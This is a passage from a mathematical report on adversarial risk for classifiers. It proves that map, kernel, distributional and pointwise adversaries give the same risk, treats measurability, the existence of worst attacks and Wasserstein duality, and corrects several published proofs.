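The projection argument doesn't cover a set that a proof expands, complements and expands again, because the complement of an analytic set need not be analytic. Awasthi and colleagues need such sets, so they claim that in Euclidean space the expansion of any universally measurable set is universally measurable.

Their proof of this stronger claim has a gap. It applies the map (h, x) ↦ (h, x + h) to pairs with h in the closed ball of radius ε around the origin and x in A, and takes the image to be all pairs with h in the ball and the second point in A^⊕ε. But if A contains only the origin, the image contains only the pairs (h, h), a much smaller set. The result for Borel sets doesn't use this step.

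Pydi and Jog extend the repair to upper semi-analytic losses, which include every Borel loss. A loss is upper semi-analytic if, for every t, the set where it exceeds t is analytic. Expanding an analytic set gives another analytic set, so the highest loss within reach is also upper semi-analytic and can be averaged under the completed distribution.

For the 0-1 loss with two labels, however, the wider class adds nothing, because A and A^c would both have to be analytic, which makes A Borel by Suslin's theorem.

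### Changing the expansion

Another way to avoid the problem is to replace the Minkowski expansion with the open expansion, which is always Borel. This corresponds to an adversary that can move each input only by strictly less than ε. García Trillos and colleagues note that this version of the risk is well defined without any completion, and *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2024) adopts it for this reason.

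The change matters when distances can take only discrete values. Frank mentions a budget of 8/255 per pixel for CIFAR-10. If the perturbed image's pixel values must also be multiples of 1/255, an adversary restricted to distances below 8/255 can change a pixel by at most 7/255.

The closed expansion can instead overstate the risk, because it can include inputs from which the adversary cannot reach the error region. Suppose the error region A is the open interval (0, 1). Its closed expansion is [−ε, 1 + ε], but the adversary can move an input at −ε only as far as 0, which is not in A. If all class-0 inputs are at −ε, the closed expansion gives a class-0 error probability of 1, but the true value is 0.

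For a fixed classifier and data distribution, the three expansions give the same risk at all but countably many budgets ε. They can differ only at inputs whose distance from the error region is exactly ε. Different budgets give disjoint sets of such inputs, so at most countably many of these sets can have positive probability. At every other budget, the open and closed expansions have equal probability. The Minkowski expansion lies between them, so it has the same probability under the completed distribution.

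### Lebesgue-measurable sets and the porous-set argument

In Euclidean space, a stronger statement holds for data with a density. Lebesgue measure assigns a volume to every set that lies between two Borel sets whose difference has zero volume. Let E be the set of points at distance exactly ε from A, which is the difference between the closed and open expansions of A. Pydi and Jog prove that E is porous, meaning that every sufficiently small ball contains a smaller ball that contains no points of E and whose radius is at least a fixed positive fraction of the larger ball's radius.

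The proof is geometric. Take a point e of E and a radius r no greater than ε.

1. Since e is at distance ε from A, some point a of A is less than ε + r/4 from e.
2. Move from e towards a by r/2, and call the new point x′.
3. The ball of radius r/4 around x′ lies inside the ball of radius r around e.
4. Every point of this smaller ball is at distance less than r/4 + (ε + r/4 − r/2) = ε from a. It therefore belongs to the open expansion and not to E.

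If a ball of radius r has its centre outside E, then either the ball of radius r/4 around the same centre misses E, or it contains a point of E. In the second case, the same steps work for the ball of radius 3r/4 around that point. In both cases, the original ball contains a ball of radius at least 3r/16 that misses E.

A porous set in Euclidean space has zero volume. If E had positive volume, it would fill almost all of every sufficiently small ball around most of its points, by the Lebesgue density theorem. But at least a fraction 4^(−d) of each such ball lies outside E, where d is the dimension. The open and closed expansions therefore have the same volume, and the Minkowski expansion between them is Lebesgue measurable. If both class distributions have densities, all three expansions give the same risk.

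The argument uses the shape of the ball but not the measurability of A. Pydi and Jog point out that the Minkowski sum of two Lebesgue-measurable sets need not be Lebesgue measurable, so it matters that one of the sets here is a ball.

### Where Lebesgue measurability is not enough

R_sup can fail to be well defined for a Lebesgue-measurable A when the data has no density, contrary to Pydi and Jog's further claim that it is well defined for every such A, whatever the data distribution. Let N be a subset of [0, 1] that is not Lebesgue measurable, which exists by the axiom of choice. Let A be the set of points (n, 1) in the plane with n in N. A lies on a line, so it has zero area and is Lebesgue measurable.

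Now let class 0 be uniform on the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and let the budget be ε = 1. The only point at height 1 within reach of (t, 0) is (t, 1), so the adversary succeeds exactly when t is in N. The risk for class 0 would be the length of N, which doesn't exist even if we complete the distribution.

The set A also shows that Lebesgue-measurable and universally measurable sets are different classes, because A has no probability under the uniform distribution on the segment from (0, 1) to (1, 1). García Trillos and colleagues equate the two classes in a remark, as Pydi and Jog did in the 2021 conference version of their paper.

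If the original data has a density, R_sup is well defined, but this does not guarantee that the other three risks are. Suppose class 0 is uniform on the unit square, with the same A and ε = 1. The adversary can move every point (x_1, x_2) straight up to (x_1, 1). This is a measurable map within budget, and the perturbed distribution is uniform on the top edge of the square. That distribution has no density, and the probability of A under it is undefined. R_map, R_kernel and R_dist all include this attack, so none of them is well defined for this classifier. Pydi and Jog's theorem that R_sup equals R_dist for Lebesgue-measurable sets is therefore flawed, because R_dist can be undefined for such sets.

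Requiring A to be Borel removes the problem, because every perturbed distribution then assigns a probability to A, and every completed data distribution assigns a probability to the expansion of A. For a general loss, the corresponding assumption is that the loss is Borel measurable.

Replacing a Lebesgue-measurable set with a Borel set that differs from it by zero volume can change the adversarial risk, even though it leaves the ordinary risk unchanged when the data has a density. In the last example, A has zero area, so the empty set would be a valid replacement, but its expansion is empty while the expansion of A covers a substantial part of the square. Requiring perturbed distributions to have densities would also weaken the adversary, because it could then never hit an error region of zero volume.

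### Checklist

The table assumes a non-negative loss and a positive budget. "Completed" means that the distribution must be extended to universally measurable sets.

| Space | Loss | Data distribution | R_sup | R_kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite or countable | Any | Any | Defined | Defined |
| Real line | Borel | Any | Defined | Defined |
| Euclidean | 0-1 loss of a classifier that picks the highest of several continuous scores | Any | Defined | Defined |
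| Complete and separable, with compact closed balls | Bounded and upper semi-continuous | Any | Defined | Defined |
| Complete and separable | Borel | Any | Defined if completed | Defined |
| Complete and separable | Upper semi-analytic | Any | Defined if completed | Defined if perturbed distributions are completed |
| Euclidean | Only Lebesgue measurable | Has a density | Defined | May be undefined |
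| Euclidean | Only Lebesgue measurable | Has no density | May be undefined | May be undefined |

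## Proving the inequalities and finding when they are equalities

Against a fixed classifier h, the four adversaries cause the same risk under mild conditions:

R_map(h) = R_kernel(h) = R_dist(h) = R_sup(h).

The proofs assume only that the inputs form a complete separable metric space, that there are finitely many labels, and that the loss is non-negative and Borel. R_sup is computed with the completed data distribution. The first three risks can be compared by rearranging joint distributions. Comparing them with R_sup is harder because it requires a measurable way to choose a nearly worst point for every input.

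### From a kernel to a shifted distribution

Every measurable map is a kernel that puts all its mass on one point, so R_map ≤ R_kernel. To prove that R_kernel ≤ R_dist, take a kernel family κ within budget and let ρ′_y be the distribution of the perturbed inputs in class y. The joint law of x and x′ in that class is a coupling of ρ_y and ρ′_y, and under it d(x, x′) ≤ ε with probability 1. W∞(ρ_y, ρ′_y) is the infimum of the longest move over all couplings, so it is at most ε. The distributional adversary may therefore use the distributions ρ′_y. The loss depends only on x′ and y, whose joint distribution is the same under both attacks, so the risk is the same.

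Pydi and Jog point out in the 2019 paper that the two adversaries still act differently. Their distributional adversary ignores x and draws a fresh x′ from ρ′_y. In the earlier finite example, the points 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the budget is 1. Suppose the adversary shifts these probabilities to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, which is within W∞ distance 1. A fresh draw then pairs x = 0 with x′ = 2 with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and x = 2 with x′ = 0 with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so 19% of draws are further from x than the budget allows. This does not affect the risk, because the loss does not depend on x.

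### From a shifted distribution back to a kernel

For the reverse inequality, suppose the distributional adversary has chosen distributions ρ′_y with W∞(ρ_y, ρ′_y) ≤ ε. By the limit argument in the first section, some coupling π_y of ρ_y and ρ′_y has d(x, x′) ≤ ε with probability 1. We must still turn π_y into a rule that gives the probabilities of the destinations x′ for each x, a step called disintegration.

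On a finite set, disintegration is division. The following coupling produces the shifted distribution above and moves no mass further than 1.

| From | To 0 | To 1 | To 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Dividing each row by its total gives a kernel. An input at 0 stays with probability 2/5 and moves to 1 with probability 3/5. An input at 1 stays with probability 2/3 and moves to 2 with probability 1/3. An input at 2 always stays. With the losses 0, 0.2 and 1 from the earlier example, both the shifted distribution and the kernel give a risk of 0.4.

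No map within budget produces this shifted distribution. A map would have to send all the mass at 0 to the point 1, because no other point ends up with as much as 0.5. The mass at 1 would then have to go to 2, and the mass at 2 to 0, which is too far.

On a continuous space, a single starting point usually has probability zero, so the general construction uses densities instead of dividing by that probability. As in the proof of the randomisation lemma, the destinations can be treated as real numbers by Kuratowski's theorem.

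1. Fix a Borel set B of destinations. The function A ↦ π_y(A × B) is a measure that is zero whenever ρ_y(A) = 0. By the Radon–Nikodym theorem it has a density g_B, so that π_y(A × B) = ∫_A g_B(x) ρ_y(dx). The number g_B(x) is a candidate for the probability that x goes to B.
2. Each density is determined only up to a set of probability zero. There are uncountably many sets B, so these exceptional sets could together cover everything. To avoid this, use only the half-lines (−∞, q] with q rational. There are countably many of them, so their exceptional sets together still have probability zero.
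3. For every other x, the candidates for the half-lines fit together into a cumulative distribution function, which determines a probability measure λ_{y,x}. On the exceptional set, let λ_{y,x} leave x in place.
4. The formula π_y(A × B) = ∫_A λ_{y,x}(B) ρ_y(dx) holds for half-lines, and extends from them to all Borel sets B.

The measures λ_{y,x} form a kernel. Since π_y gives probability zero to moves longer than ε, λ_{y,x} puts all its mass within ε of x for almost every x. The kernel is therefore within budget and produces the distribution ρ′_y. This proves R_dist ≤ R_kernel, so the two risks are equal.

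This equality is Theorem 1 of the 2019 paper. Pydi and Jog state it for separable Hilbert spaces, but their proof uses only completeness and separability. In the 2022 paper, they state the inequalities R_map ≤ R_kernel ≤ R_dist and then look for conditions under which both are equalities, although they had already proved in 2019 that the second one is.

The existence of a coupling that respects the budget exactly is essential. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give an example in which it fails. The inputs are the points of a unit square, with their usual Borel sets. The data is uniform on the left edge, and the loss is 1 on the right edge and 0 elsewhere. The distance between two different points is

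- 101 plus the horizontal gap, if they are at the same height;
- 100 plus the horizontal and vertical gaps, if they are not.

Moving horizontally across the square has cost 102, and moving across with a change of height v > 0 has cost 101 + v. No input can reach the right edge within a budget of 101, so R_sup and R_kernel are zero. But the adversary can move the whole left edge to the right edge while swapping neighbouring short segments, and the largest cost is then only slightly more than 101. W∞ is the infimum of these largest costs, which is exactly 101, so the distributional adversary may use the uniform distribution on the right edge and R_dist = 1.

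The example does not satisfy the conditions above because all points are at least 100 apart in this distance, so the space is not separable. The limit argument fails because crossings with ever smaller changes of height converge to a horizontal crossing, where the cost jumps up to 102.

### From a kernel to a map

The randomisation lemma extends the earlier mixture argument to infinite spaces. For a kernel family κ within budget, it gives measurable functions g_y such that g_y(x, u) has distribution κ_{y,x} when u is uniform on [0, 1].

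If we draw x from ρ_y and u independently of x, then d(x, g_y(x, u)) ≤ ε with probability 1. By Fubini's theorem, for almost every u, the map x ↦ g_y(x, u) moves ρ_y-almost every x by at most ε. Since there are finitely many labels, almost every u has this property for all labels simultaneously.

Let r(u) be the risk that the maps g_y(·, u) cause. The risk of κ is the average of r(u) over u, and r(u) ≤ R_map for almost every u, so the risk of κ is at most R_map. This gives R_kernel ≤ R_map.

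A randomised adversary is therefore no stronger than a deterministic one against a fixed classifier. If a random attack causes a finite risk, the adversary could instead fix a value of u for which the resulting map causes at least as much risk. This proof doesn't involve R_sup, so it avoids the measurability problems of the previous section. It applies to every non-negative Borel loss, including those for which no worst attack exists.

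### The pointwise worst case as an upper bound

S_y(x) denotes the supremum of loss(x′, y) over all x′ within ε of x. For almost every x, a kernel within budget puts all its mass on points where the loss is at most S_y(x), so the average loss under the kernel is also at most S_y(x). Averaging over x and y gives R_kernel ≤ R_sup.

*Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* contains a converse for Euclidean space. If W∞(α, β) > ε, then some bounded continuous loss has a higher average under β than the average under α of its highest value within distance ε of each point. Enlarging the W∞ ball would therefore make R_dist exceed R_sup for some loss.

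For example, let α be uniform on [0, 2] and β uniform on [1, 3], so that their W∞ distance is 1, and let the budget be 0.5. Let the loss be x, clipped to [0, 4]. Its average under β is 2. The adversary can raise the loss at a point x in [0, 2] to at most x + 0.5, which averages 1.5 under α.

The general proof uses Strassen's theorem. If no coupling stays within the budget, the theorem gives a closed set A with β(A) > α(A^⊕ε). The proof then takes as the loss a continuous function that equals 1 on A and falls quickly to 0 outside it.

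### Choosing a nearly worst point for every input

The last inequality to prove is R_sup ≤ R_map + δ for every δ > 0. By the definition of a supremum, every x has some point within reach whose loss is nearly S_y(x). But choosing such a point separately for each x can produce a non-measurable function, and the map adversary may use only measurable functions.

If the loss is continuous and the space is Euclidean, a simple rule works:

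1. List countably many displacements h_1, h_2, … that are dense in the closed ball of radius ε around the origin. By continuity, the supremum of the loss over x + h_1, x + h_2, … equals S_y(x).
2. Send x to x + h_n, where n is the first index for which the loss at x + h_n is above S_y(x) − δ.

For each n, the inputs assigned to n form a Borel set and all move by the same displacement, so the map is Borel.

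This rule fails for discontinuous losses. If the loss is 1 at a single point and 0 elsewhere, the listed displacements lead to that point from only countably many inputs. A general loss requires a measurable selection theorem, which provides measurable functions that pick one element from each of a family of sets. The relevant theorem is due to Jankov and von Neumann. For any Borel set A, it gives a universally measurable map φ that sends every x in the Minkowski expansion A^⊕ε to a point of A within ε of x. The proof puts the possible choices in dictionary order:

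1. The pairs (x, x′) with x′ in A and d(x, x′) ≤ ε form a Borel set. If this set is non-empty, it is a continuous image of the space of infinite sequences of positive integers. Each pair therefore has at least one sequence as its code.
2. For a fixed x in A^⊕ε, the codes of all pairs whose first point is x form a non-empty closed set. Such a set has a first element in dictionary order, with the smallest possible first entry, then the smallest possible second entry given the first, and so on.
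3. Let φ(x) be the second point of the pair with this code.
4. The inputs whose chosen code starts with a given string form a set built from analytic sets by complements and countable unions. Analytic sets are universally measurable, so φ is universally measurable too.

A general loss can be divided into layers, and the theorem for sets applies to each one. Fix δ > 0, and let A_k be the set of points where the loss for label y exceeds kδ, for k = 0, 1, 2, and so on. If S_y(x) is positive and finite, exactly one k satisfies kδ < S_y(x) ≤ (k + 1)δ. Some point within reach of x has a loss above kδ, so x is in A_k^⊕ε. The selection theorem for A_k gives a destination whose loss is greater than kδ ≥ S_y(x) − δ. Where S_y(x) = 0, the adversary leaves x in place.

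If S_y(x) is infinite with positive probability, R_sup is infinite. R_map is infinite too, because the adversary can send the inputs where S_y(x) is infinite to points with losses above any chosen number.

The combined map φ is universally measurable, but the map adversary in this report uses Borel maps. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* gets a Borel map from a universally measurable one by working one coordinate at a time, and remarks that its proof relies heavily on the space being Euclidean. A similar argument works in any separable metric space. Such a space has countably many open sets U_1, U_2, … whose unions give every open set. For each n, the set of inputs that φ sends into U_n differs from a Borel set only inside a Borel set N_n of probability zero. Let T leave every input in the union of the N_n unchanged and agree with φ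 everywhere else. Then T is Borel, agrees with φ almost everywhere and stays within budget at every input.

Let T_y be the resulting map for label y. If R_sup is finite, then

R_sup(h) = Σ_y P(y) · E_{x∼ρ_y}[S_y(x)] ≤ Σ_y P(y) · E_{x∼ρ_y}[loss(T_y(x), y)] + δ ≤ R_map(h) + δ.

Letting δ shrink to zero gives R_sup ≤ R_map. Since R_map ≤ R_kernel ≤ R_sup and R_kernel = R_dist, all four risks are equal.

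### Selecting distributions, and computing with maps

A kernel adversary can choose a probability distribution for each input instead of a point. In a related problem, *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) selects a probability measure supported in the ε-ball around each x. These measures depend measurably on x and form a Markov kernel, which the paper interprets as one step of a random walk.

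Zhang and colleagues compare random and deterministic selections in general measurable spaces. They show that exchanging the supremum and the expectation, as in R_sup = R_kernel, requires only a random selection and a condition on the measurability of projections. The same exchange with maps uses a deterministic selection, which is a stronger requirement. Kernels therefore have a theoretical advantage in unusual spaces, but not in complete separable metric spaces, where both kinds of selection exist.

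The equality of R_sup and R_map also suggests two ways to compute an attack, either searching for a bad point separately for each input or fitting a single function that moves all the inputs. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, use both, with a penalty on squared distance in place of a fixed budget. They found that separate searches by gradient ascent can leave the total penalty higher than necessary, because swapping the end points of two inputs may lower it without changing the total loss. Representing the attack as the gradient of a convex neural network rules this out, and training against such attacks gave the strongest overall robustness in their experiments.

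### When a worst attack exists

The four risks can be equal even when no adversary attains their common value. Suppose all the data is at x = 0 with a single label, the budget is 1, and the loss at x′ is x′ for 0 ≤ x′ < 1 and zero elsewhere. Sending 0 to 1 − δ gives a risk of 1 − δ for any small δ > 0, so all four risks equal 1. But the loss is below 1 at every point, so every deterministic map gives a risk below 1. Every randomised adversary does too, because an average of numbers below 1 is also below 1. If the loss at x′ = 1 were 1 instead of 0, sending 0 to 1 would attain the common value.

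When R_sup is finite, the difference between R_sup and a kernel's risk is the average, over x and y, of S_y(x) minus the kernel's expected loss. This shortfall is nonnegative except on a set of inputs with probability zero, so its average is zero exactly when, for almost every labelled input, the kernel puts all its mass on points where the loss equals S_y(x). A kernel is therefore a worst attack exactly when it meets this condition, which allows it to randomise only between equally harmful points.

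Ties are common with the 0-1 loss. In the threshold example with ε = 0.5, the adversary can move a class-0 input at 1.4 anywhere in [0.9, 1.9], and the classifier is wrong on all of [1.5, 1.9]. Moving the input to 1.5, to 1.9 or to a point drawn uniformly between them therefore gives a loss of 1. The adversary cannot move a class-0 input at 0.5 as far as the threshold, so every move within budget gives a loss of 0.

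If the four risks are finite and some kernel is a worst attack, then some map is also a worst attack. The kernel's risk is the average of the risks r(u) of its maps, and almost all of these risks are at most R_map. If the average equals R_map, almost all of the maps must have risk exactly R_map.

When the supremum of the risk is infinite, a kernel can reach it even if no map does. Suppose all the data is at 0, the budget is 1, and the loss at x′ is 1/x′ for 0 < x′ ≤ 1 and zero elsewhere. Every map gives a finite risk, but the kernel that draws x′ uniformly from (0, 1] gives an infinite risk.

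**Losses with finitely many values.** With the 0-1 loss and a Borel error region for each label, a worst map always exists. The loss is always 0 or 1, so any point within reach whose loss is within 1/2 of the supremum attains it. The selection argument with δ = 1/2 therefore gives a worst map. This is how Pydi and Jog prove their Theorem 3. Their map sends exactly the inputs in A^⊕ε into the error region A. The construction doesn't require a nearest point of A, which may not exist if A is open. The same reasoning covers any loss with finitely many values, as long as δ is smaller than the smallest gap between them.

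**Upper semi-continuous losses.** If closed balls are compact and the loss is real-valued and upper semi-continuous, the loss attains its maximum on every closed ball. S_y is then Borel, so the pairs (x, x′) within budget for which loss(x′, y) = S_y(x) form a Borel set. We can use the dictionary-order argument to select a worst point x′ for every x from this set.

Meunier and colleagues also prove that a worst distribution exists without selecting points. Their Proposition 1 shows that the set of joint distributions of inputs and labels that the adversary can produce within budget is convex and compact under weak convergence. If a compact set K holds most of the data, its expansion is also compact, because closed balls are compact. Every distribution the adversary can produce puts at least as much mass on this expansion as the data puts on K, so no mass can escape to infinity along a sequence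 of attacks. For a bounded upper semi-continuous loss, the risk is upper semi-continuous on the compact set of distributions, so it attains its maximum.

The same proposition describes the set as an optimal transport ball. Moving a point has zero cost if the point stays within ε of its original position and keeps its label, and infinite cost otherwise. The average cost is therefore either zero or infinite, so balls of every finite radius contain the same distributions.

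When closed balls are not compact, upper semi-continuity does not guarantee that the adversary can attain the supremum of the risk. One counterexample is the space of points 1, 2, 3, …, with distance 1 between any two different points and loss 1 − 1/n at n. This space is complete and separable, and every function on it is continuous. If all the data is at the point 1 and the budget is 1, the adversary can move it to any point, but the loss never reaches its supremum of 1. Moving the data to ever larger n brings the risk closer to 1, but the resulting distributions have no limit.

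The table summarises the conditions, for a non-negative loss and a metric space that is complete and separable.

| Loss | Closed balls | Are the four risks equal? | Does a worst map always exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borel, with finitely many values | Any | Yes | Yes |
| Real-valued and upper semi-continuous | Compact | Yes | Yes |
| Real-valued and upper semi-continuous | Not compact | Yes | No |
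| Any other Borel loss | Any | Yes | No |
| Upper semi-analytic | Any | Yes, if perturbed distributions are completed | No |
| Only Lebesgue measurable, in Euclidean space | Compact | Some risks may be undefined | No |

### What the published theorems cover

Several papers proved parts of this result, often under stronger conditions than their arguments require. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) sends each input to a point of maximum loss and shows that the worst-case risk equals the ordinary risk under the push-forward distribution. This is R_sup = R_map when the maximum point can be chosen measurably. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves R_sup = R_dist for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values.

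In 2021, Meunier and colleagues presented their Proposition 2 as settling the link between R_kernel and R_sup that Pydi and Jog had left open. According to the proposition, the pointwise risk equals the highest risk over the distributions the adversary can produce, and some distribution attains this maximum. They assume that closed balls are compact and that the loss is bounded and upper semi-continuous. The result also covers a classifier drawn at random from a fixed distribution, because the average loss over the possible classifiers has the same properties. They also remark that a deterministic best attack always exists in this setting.

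Their proposition settles the link under these assumptions. The 2018 result for continuous and finitely valued losses is an exact reformulation of adversarial risk as a worst case over distributions, though they wrote that nobody had yet found one. *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2021) already describes the equivalence with an ∞-Wasserstein problem as well known.

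Pydi and Jog proved equality for losses that need not be upper semi-continuous. Their Theorem 3 shows that R_sup = R_map = R_dist for the 0-1 loss with two labels and a Borel decision region. The theorem doesn't include R_kernel, but R_kernel lies between R_map and R_dist, so it must have the same value.

Their Theorem 4 states that R_sup = R_dist for general losses that are upper semi-analytic, and that R_map and R_kernel also equal this value if the loss is upper semi-continuous as well. The second result doesn't need this extra assumption. In Lemma 5.2, which they use to prove the first result, they construct for each δ > 0 a universally measurable map that moves each input by at most ε and comes within δ of the highest loss. Their definition of the map adversary allows such maps, so R_sup ≤ R_map + δ. All four risks are therefore equal for every upper semi-analytic loss, and upper semi-continuity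 matters only for whether a worst map exists.

Lemma 5.2 also claims that an upper semi-continuous loss always has a worst map in a complete separable metric space. The example with the points 1, 2, 3, … contradicts this. The proof assumes that the closed ball around x is compact, which is not true in every such space. The claim holds if closed balls are also assumed to be compact, as Meunier and colleagues do. A similar error appears in their preliminary lemma on the 0-1 loss, where they extract a convergent subsequence from a bounded sequence. It doesn't affect the result, because a supremum of zeros and ones equals 1 only if one of the values is 1.

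Theorem 5 takes a different route in Euclidean space. Pydi and Jog show that the function v(A) = ρ_y(A^⊕ε) satisfies

v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≤ v(A) + v(B).

This holds because the expansion of a union is the union of the expansions, while the expansion of an intersection can be smaller than the intersection of the expansions. For instance, with ε = 1, the intervals [0, 1] and [2, 3] don't intersect, but their expansions share [1, 2]. They use this property to derive R_sup = R_dist and the existence of a worst distribution, without constructing a map. Theorem 3 already gives a stronger result for Borel sets. Theorem 5 was meant to extend the equality to all Lebesgue-measurable sets, but R_dist may be undefined for those.

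In Euclidean space, *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* states that R_sup = R_dist for every Borel loss. Its proof constructs a Borel map that nearly attains the worst-case risk, so R_map and R_kernel also equal R_sup. Zhang and colleagues prove R_sup = R_dist for measurable losses in every complete separable metric space, without assuming semi-continuity or compact balls. They also allow any continuous cost function for moving a point instead of the metric, provided the cost is zero when the point doesn't move.

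## Changing the budget or what the adversary knows

Against a fixed classifier, a randomised adversary can be stronger than a deterministic one if the budget limits only the average move, but not if the budget limits every move. The adversary's strength also depends on whether it sees the label before it moves the input.

### A limit on the average distance

Suppose all the data is at 0 with a single label, the classifier is wrong exactly when x′ ≥ 1, and the adversary may move inputs by 0.3 on average. A map sends all the mass to one point, which must be within 0.3 of 0, so every allowed map gives a risk of 0. A kernel can send 30% of the mass to 1 and leave the rest in place, which makes the average distance and the risk both 0.3. No kernel does better, because the loss at x′ is at most |x′| and the expected loss therefore cannot exceed the average distance.

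The earlier proof that R_kernel ≤ R_map splits a kernel into maps, almost all of which stay within the budget. An average budget limits only the average cost of these maps, so some can exceed the budget if others stay below it. In the example, a map with weight 0.3 moves the data by 1, and a map with weight 0.7 leaves it in place.

We can plot each map as a point, with its average distance on one axis and its risk on the other. The point for a kernel is an average of the points for its maps. With an average budget of b, the highest risk from a map jumps from 0 to 1 at b = 1, while the highest risk from a kernel equals min(b, 1), so it rises steadily from 0 to 1.

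The gap depends on atoms, which are single points with positive probability. If the data were spread evenly over [0, 0.001] instead, a map could send 30% of the inputs to 1 and leave the rest in place. More generally, if the data has no atoms, Lyapunov's convexity theorem implies that a single map can match the average distance and risk of any mixture of two maps. The single map applies one of the two maps on a suitable set of inputs and the other elsewhere.

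### The price of distance

The value 0.3 also follows from a dual formula, which replaces the limit on distance with a price λ per unit of distance. At price λ, moving the data to 1 earns a loss of 1 and costs λ, while leaving it in place earns and costs nothing. The adversary's best net gain is therefore max(0, 1 − λ). Adding the value of the whole budget at that price gives an upper bound on the risk:

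h(λ) = 0.3λ + max(0, 1 − λ).

| Price λ | Best response | Distance it uses | h(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Move to 1 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 1 | Either | 0 or 1 | 0.30 |
| 1.5 | Stay at 0 | 0 | 0.45 |

h(λ) equals 1 − 0.7λ for λ below 1 and 0.3λ for λ above 1. It falls until λ = 1 and then rises, so its minimum is h(1) = 0.3, the risk from the best kernel.

At λ = 1 both responses are best. One uses more distance than the budget allows and the other uses less, so neither is the best attack under the budget. A mixture with weight 0.3 on moving uses exactly the available distance. The mixture is also best at λ = 1, because both responses are, and its risk equals the upper bound.

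The general formula limits the average of d(x, x′)^p to ε^p, for some p ≥ 1. With a single label, it is

sup E[loss(x′)] = min_{λ ≥ 0} { λε^p + E[ sup_{x′} ( loss(x′) − λ d(x, x′)^p ) ] }.

One direction has a short proof. For any kernel within the average budget and any λ ≥ 0, E[loss(x′)] is at most E[loss(x′) − λ d(x, x′)^p] + λε^p, and the first term is at most the expected supremum of loss(x′) − λ d(x, x′)^p over x′. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, proved the other direction for complete separable metric spaces and upper semi-continuous losses that grow no faster than a multiple of d^p. In the main case, they take one value of λ just below the optimum and one just above it, and for each they choose a map that nearly attains the supremum. The map for the lower value uses at least about the whole budget, and the map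 for the higher value uses at most about the whole budget. Mixing the two in the right proportion, and leaving a little mass unmoved if necessary, gives an attack that respects the budget and nearly attains the minimum of the upper bound over λ.

For N equally likely data points, Gao and Kleywegt show that if a worst attack exists, then there is one that randomises at most one point, splitting its mass between two destinations. With the 0-1 loss, the adversary can find such an attack greedily by moving the inputs closest to the error region first.

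For example, suppose four equally likely inputs are at distances 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 from the error region, and the average budget is 0.25. The four distances moved can add up to at most 1. Moving the first two inputs uses 0.6, and the remaining 0.4 is enough to move half the mass of the third, so the risk is 2.5/4 = 0.625. A map can move only whole inputs, and moving any three would require at least 1.4, so the best map causes a risk of 0.5.

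If the N points are distinct and the loss is between 0 and 1, the gap is at most 1/N. The adversary can send all the mass of the split point to the nearer of its two destinations, which uses no more of the budget than splitting it and changes the loss at only one point. With 50,000 data points the gap is at most 0.00002, so randomisation matters mainly when a few points have much of the probability.

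Gao and Kleywegt also identify a case in which maps are enough even with large atoms. If the inputs form a convex set, the loss is concave and d(x, x′)^p is convex in x′, the adversary can replace a random destination with its mean without lowering the expected loss or using more of the budget. Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 0 to 1, all the data is at 0, the loss is √x′ and the adversary can move the data by an average distance of 0.3. Moving everything to 0.3 gives a risk of √0.3 ≈ 0.55, while sending 30% of the mass to 1 gives only 0.3. The 0-1 loss of a classifier that is right on some inputs and wrong on others is not concave, because it jumps at the decision boundary.

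### A penalty in place of a limit

If a penalty replaces the budget, the adversary maximises E[loss(x′) − λ d(x, x′)^p] for a fixed λ, with no other limit on distance. It can then optimise the attack on each input separately, because the inputs no longer share a budget. If it randomises over destinations for an input, its expected penalised loss is an average over those destinations, which cannot exceed the largest penalised loss among them. A deterministic attack that sends every input to its best destination is therefore optimal, provided that these destinations exist and the adversary can choose them measurably.

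Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues construct such a map for a penalty on squared Euclidean distance. They assume that λ > 0, that the loss is differentiable and Lipschitz in the data point (it changes by at most L times the distance moved), and that the data distribution has finite second moments. It does not need a density, so the result covers finite datasets. The proof has four steps:

1. The loss grows at most linearly with distance and the penalty grows quadratically. The penalised loss is therefore very low far from x, and since it is continuous, it attains a maximum.
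2. For each x, the best destinations form a non-empty closed set. A measurable selection theorem gives a Borel map T that sends every x to one of them.
3. Any competing distribution comes from a coupling with the original data, and disintegration turns this coupling into a kernel. The kernel's expected penalised loss at x is at most the maximum, which T attains.
4. T also reaches its final distribution at the lowest possible total squared distance. If another coupling reached the same distribution more cheaply, it would have the same expected loss and a smaller penalty, so T would not have been optimal.

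For a finite dataset the second step is unnecessary, because the adversary can simply pick a best destination for each point.

These assumptions also limit how far T moves any input. Moving x by r raises the loss by at most Lr and incurs a penalty of λr². T does at least as well as leaving x in place, so λr² ≤ Lr, which gives r ≤ L/λ. The 0-1 loss is not Lipschitz, but if its error region is closed, every input in Euclidean space still has a best destination, either its current position or a nearest point of the region.

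A penalty and an average limit are not interchangeable for a deterministic adversary. In the example with all the data at 0, the best map moves everything by 1 when λ < 1 and moves nothing when λ > 1. No choice of λ makes the best map move the data by 0.3 on average. At λ = 1 the kernel that moves 30% of the mass is also optimal, but so is every other mixture of staying and moving. When λ is tuned to reach a target average distance, the distance may therefore jump past the target.

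Ties cannot occur if the penalty is large enough. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues cite a result of Sinha and colleagues that if the gradient of the loss changes by at most M times the distance moved, then λ > M/2 guarantees a unique best destination, which gradient ascent can find. For neural networks, M is hard to bound and usually large, so a λ that satisfies the condition keeps the perturbed inputs close to the originals, which makes the adversary too weak to be much use in training.

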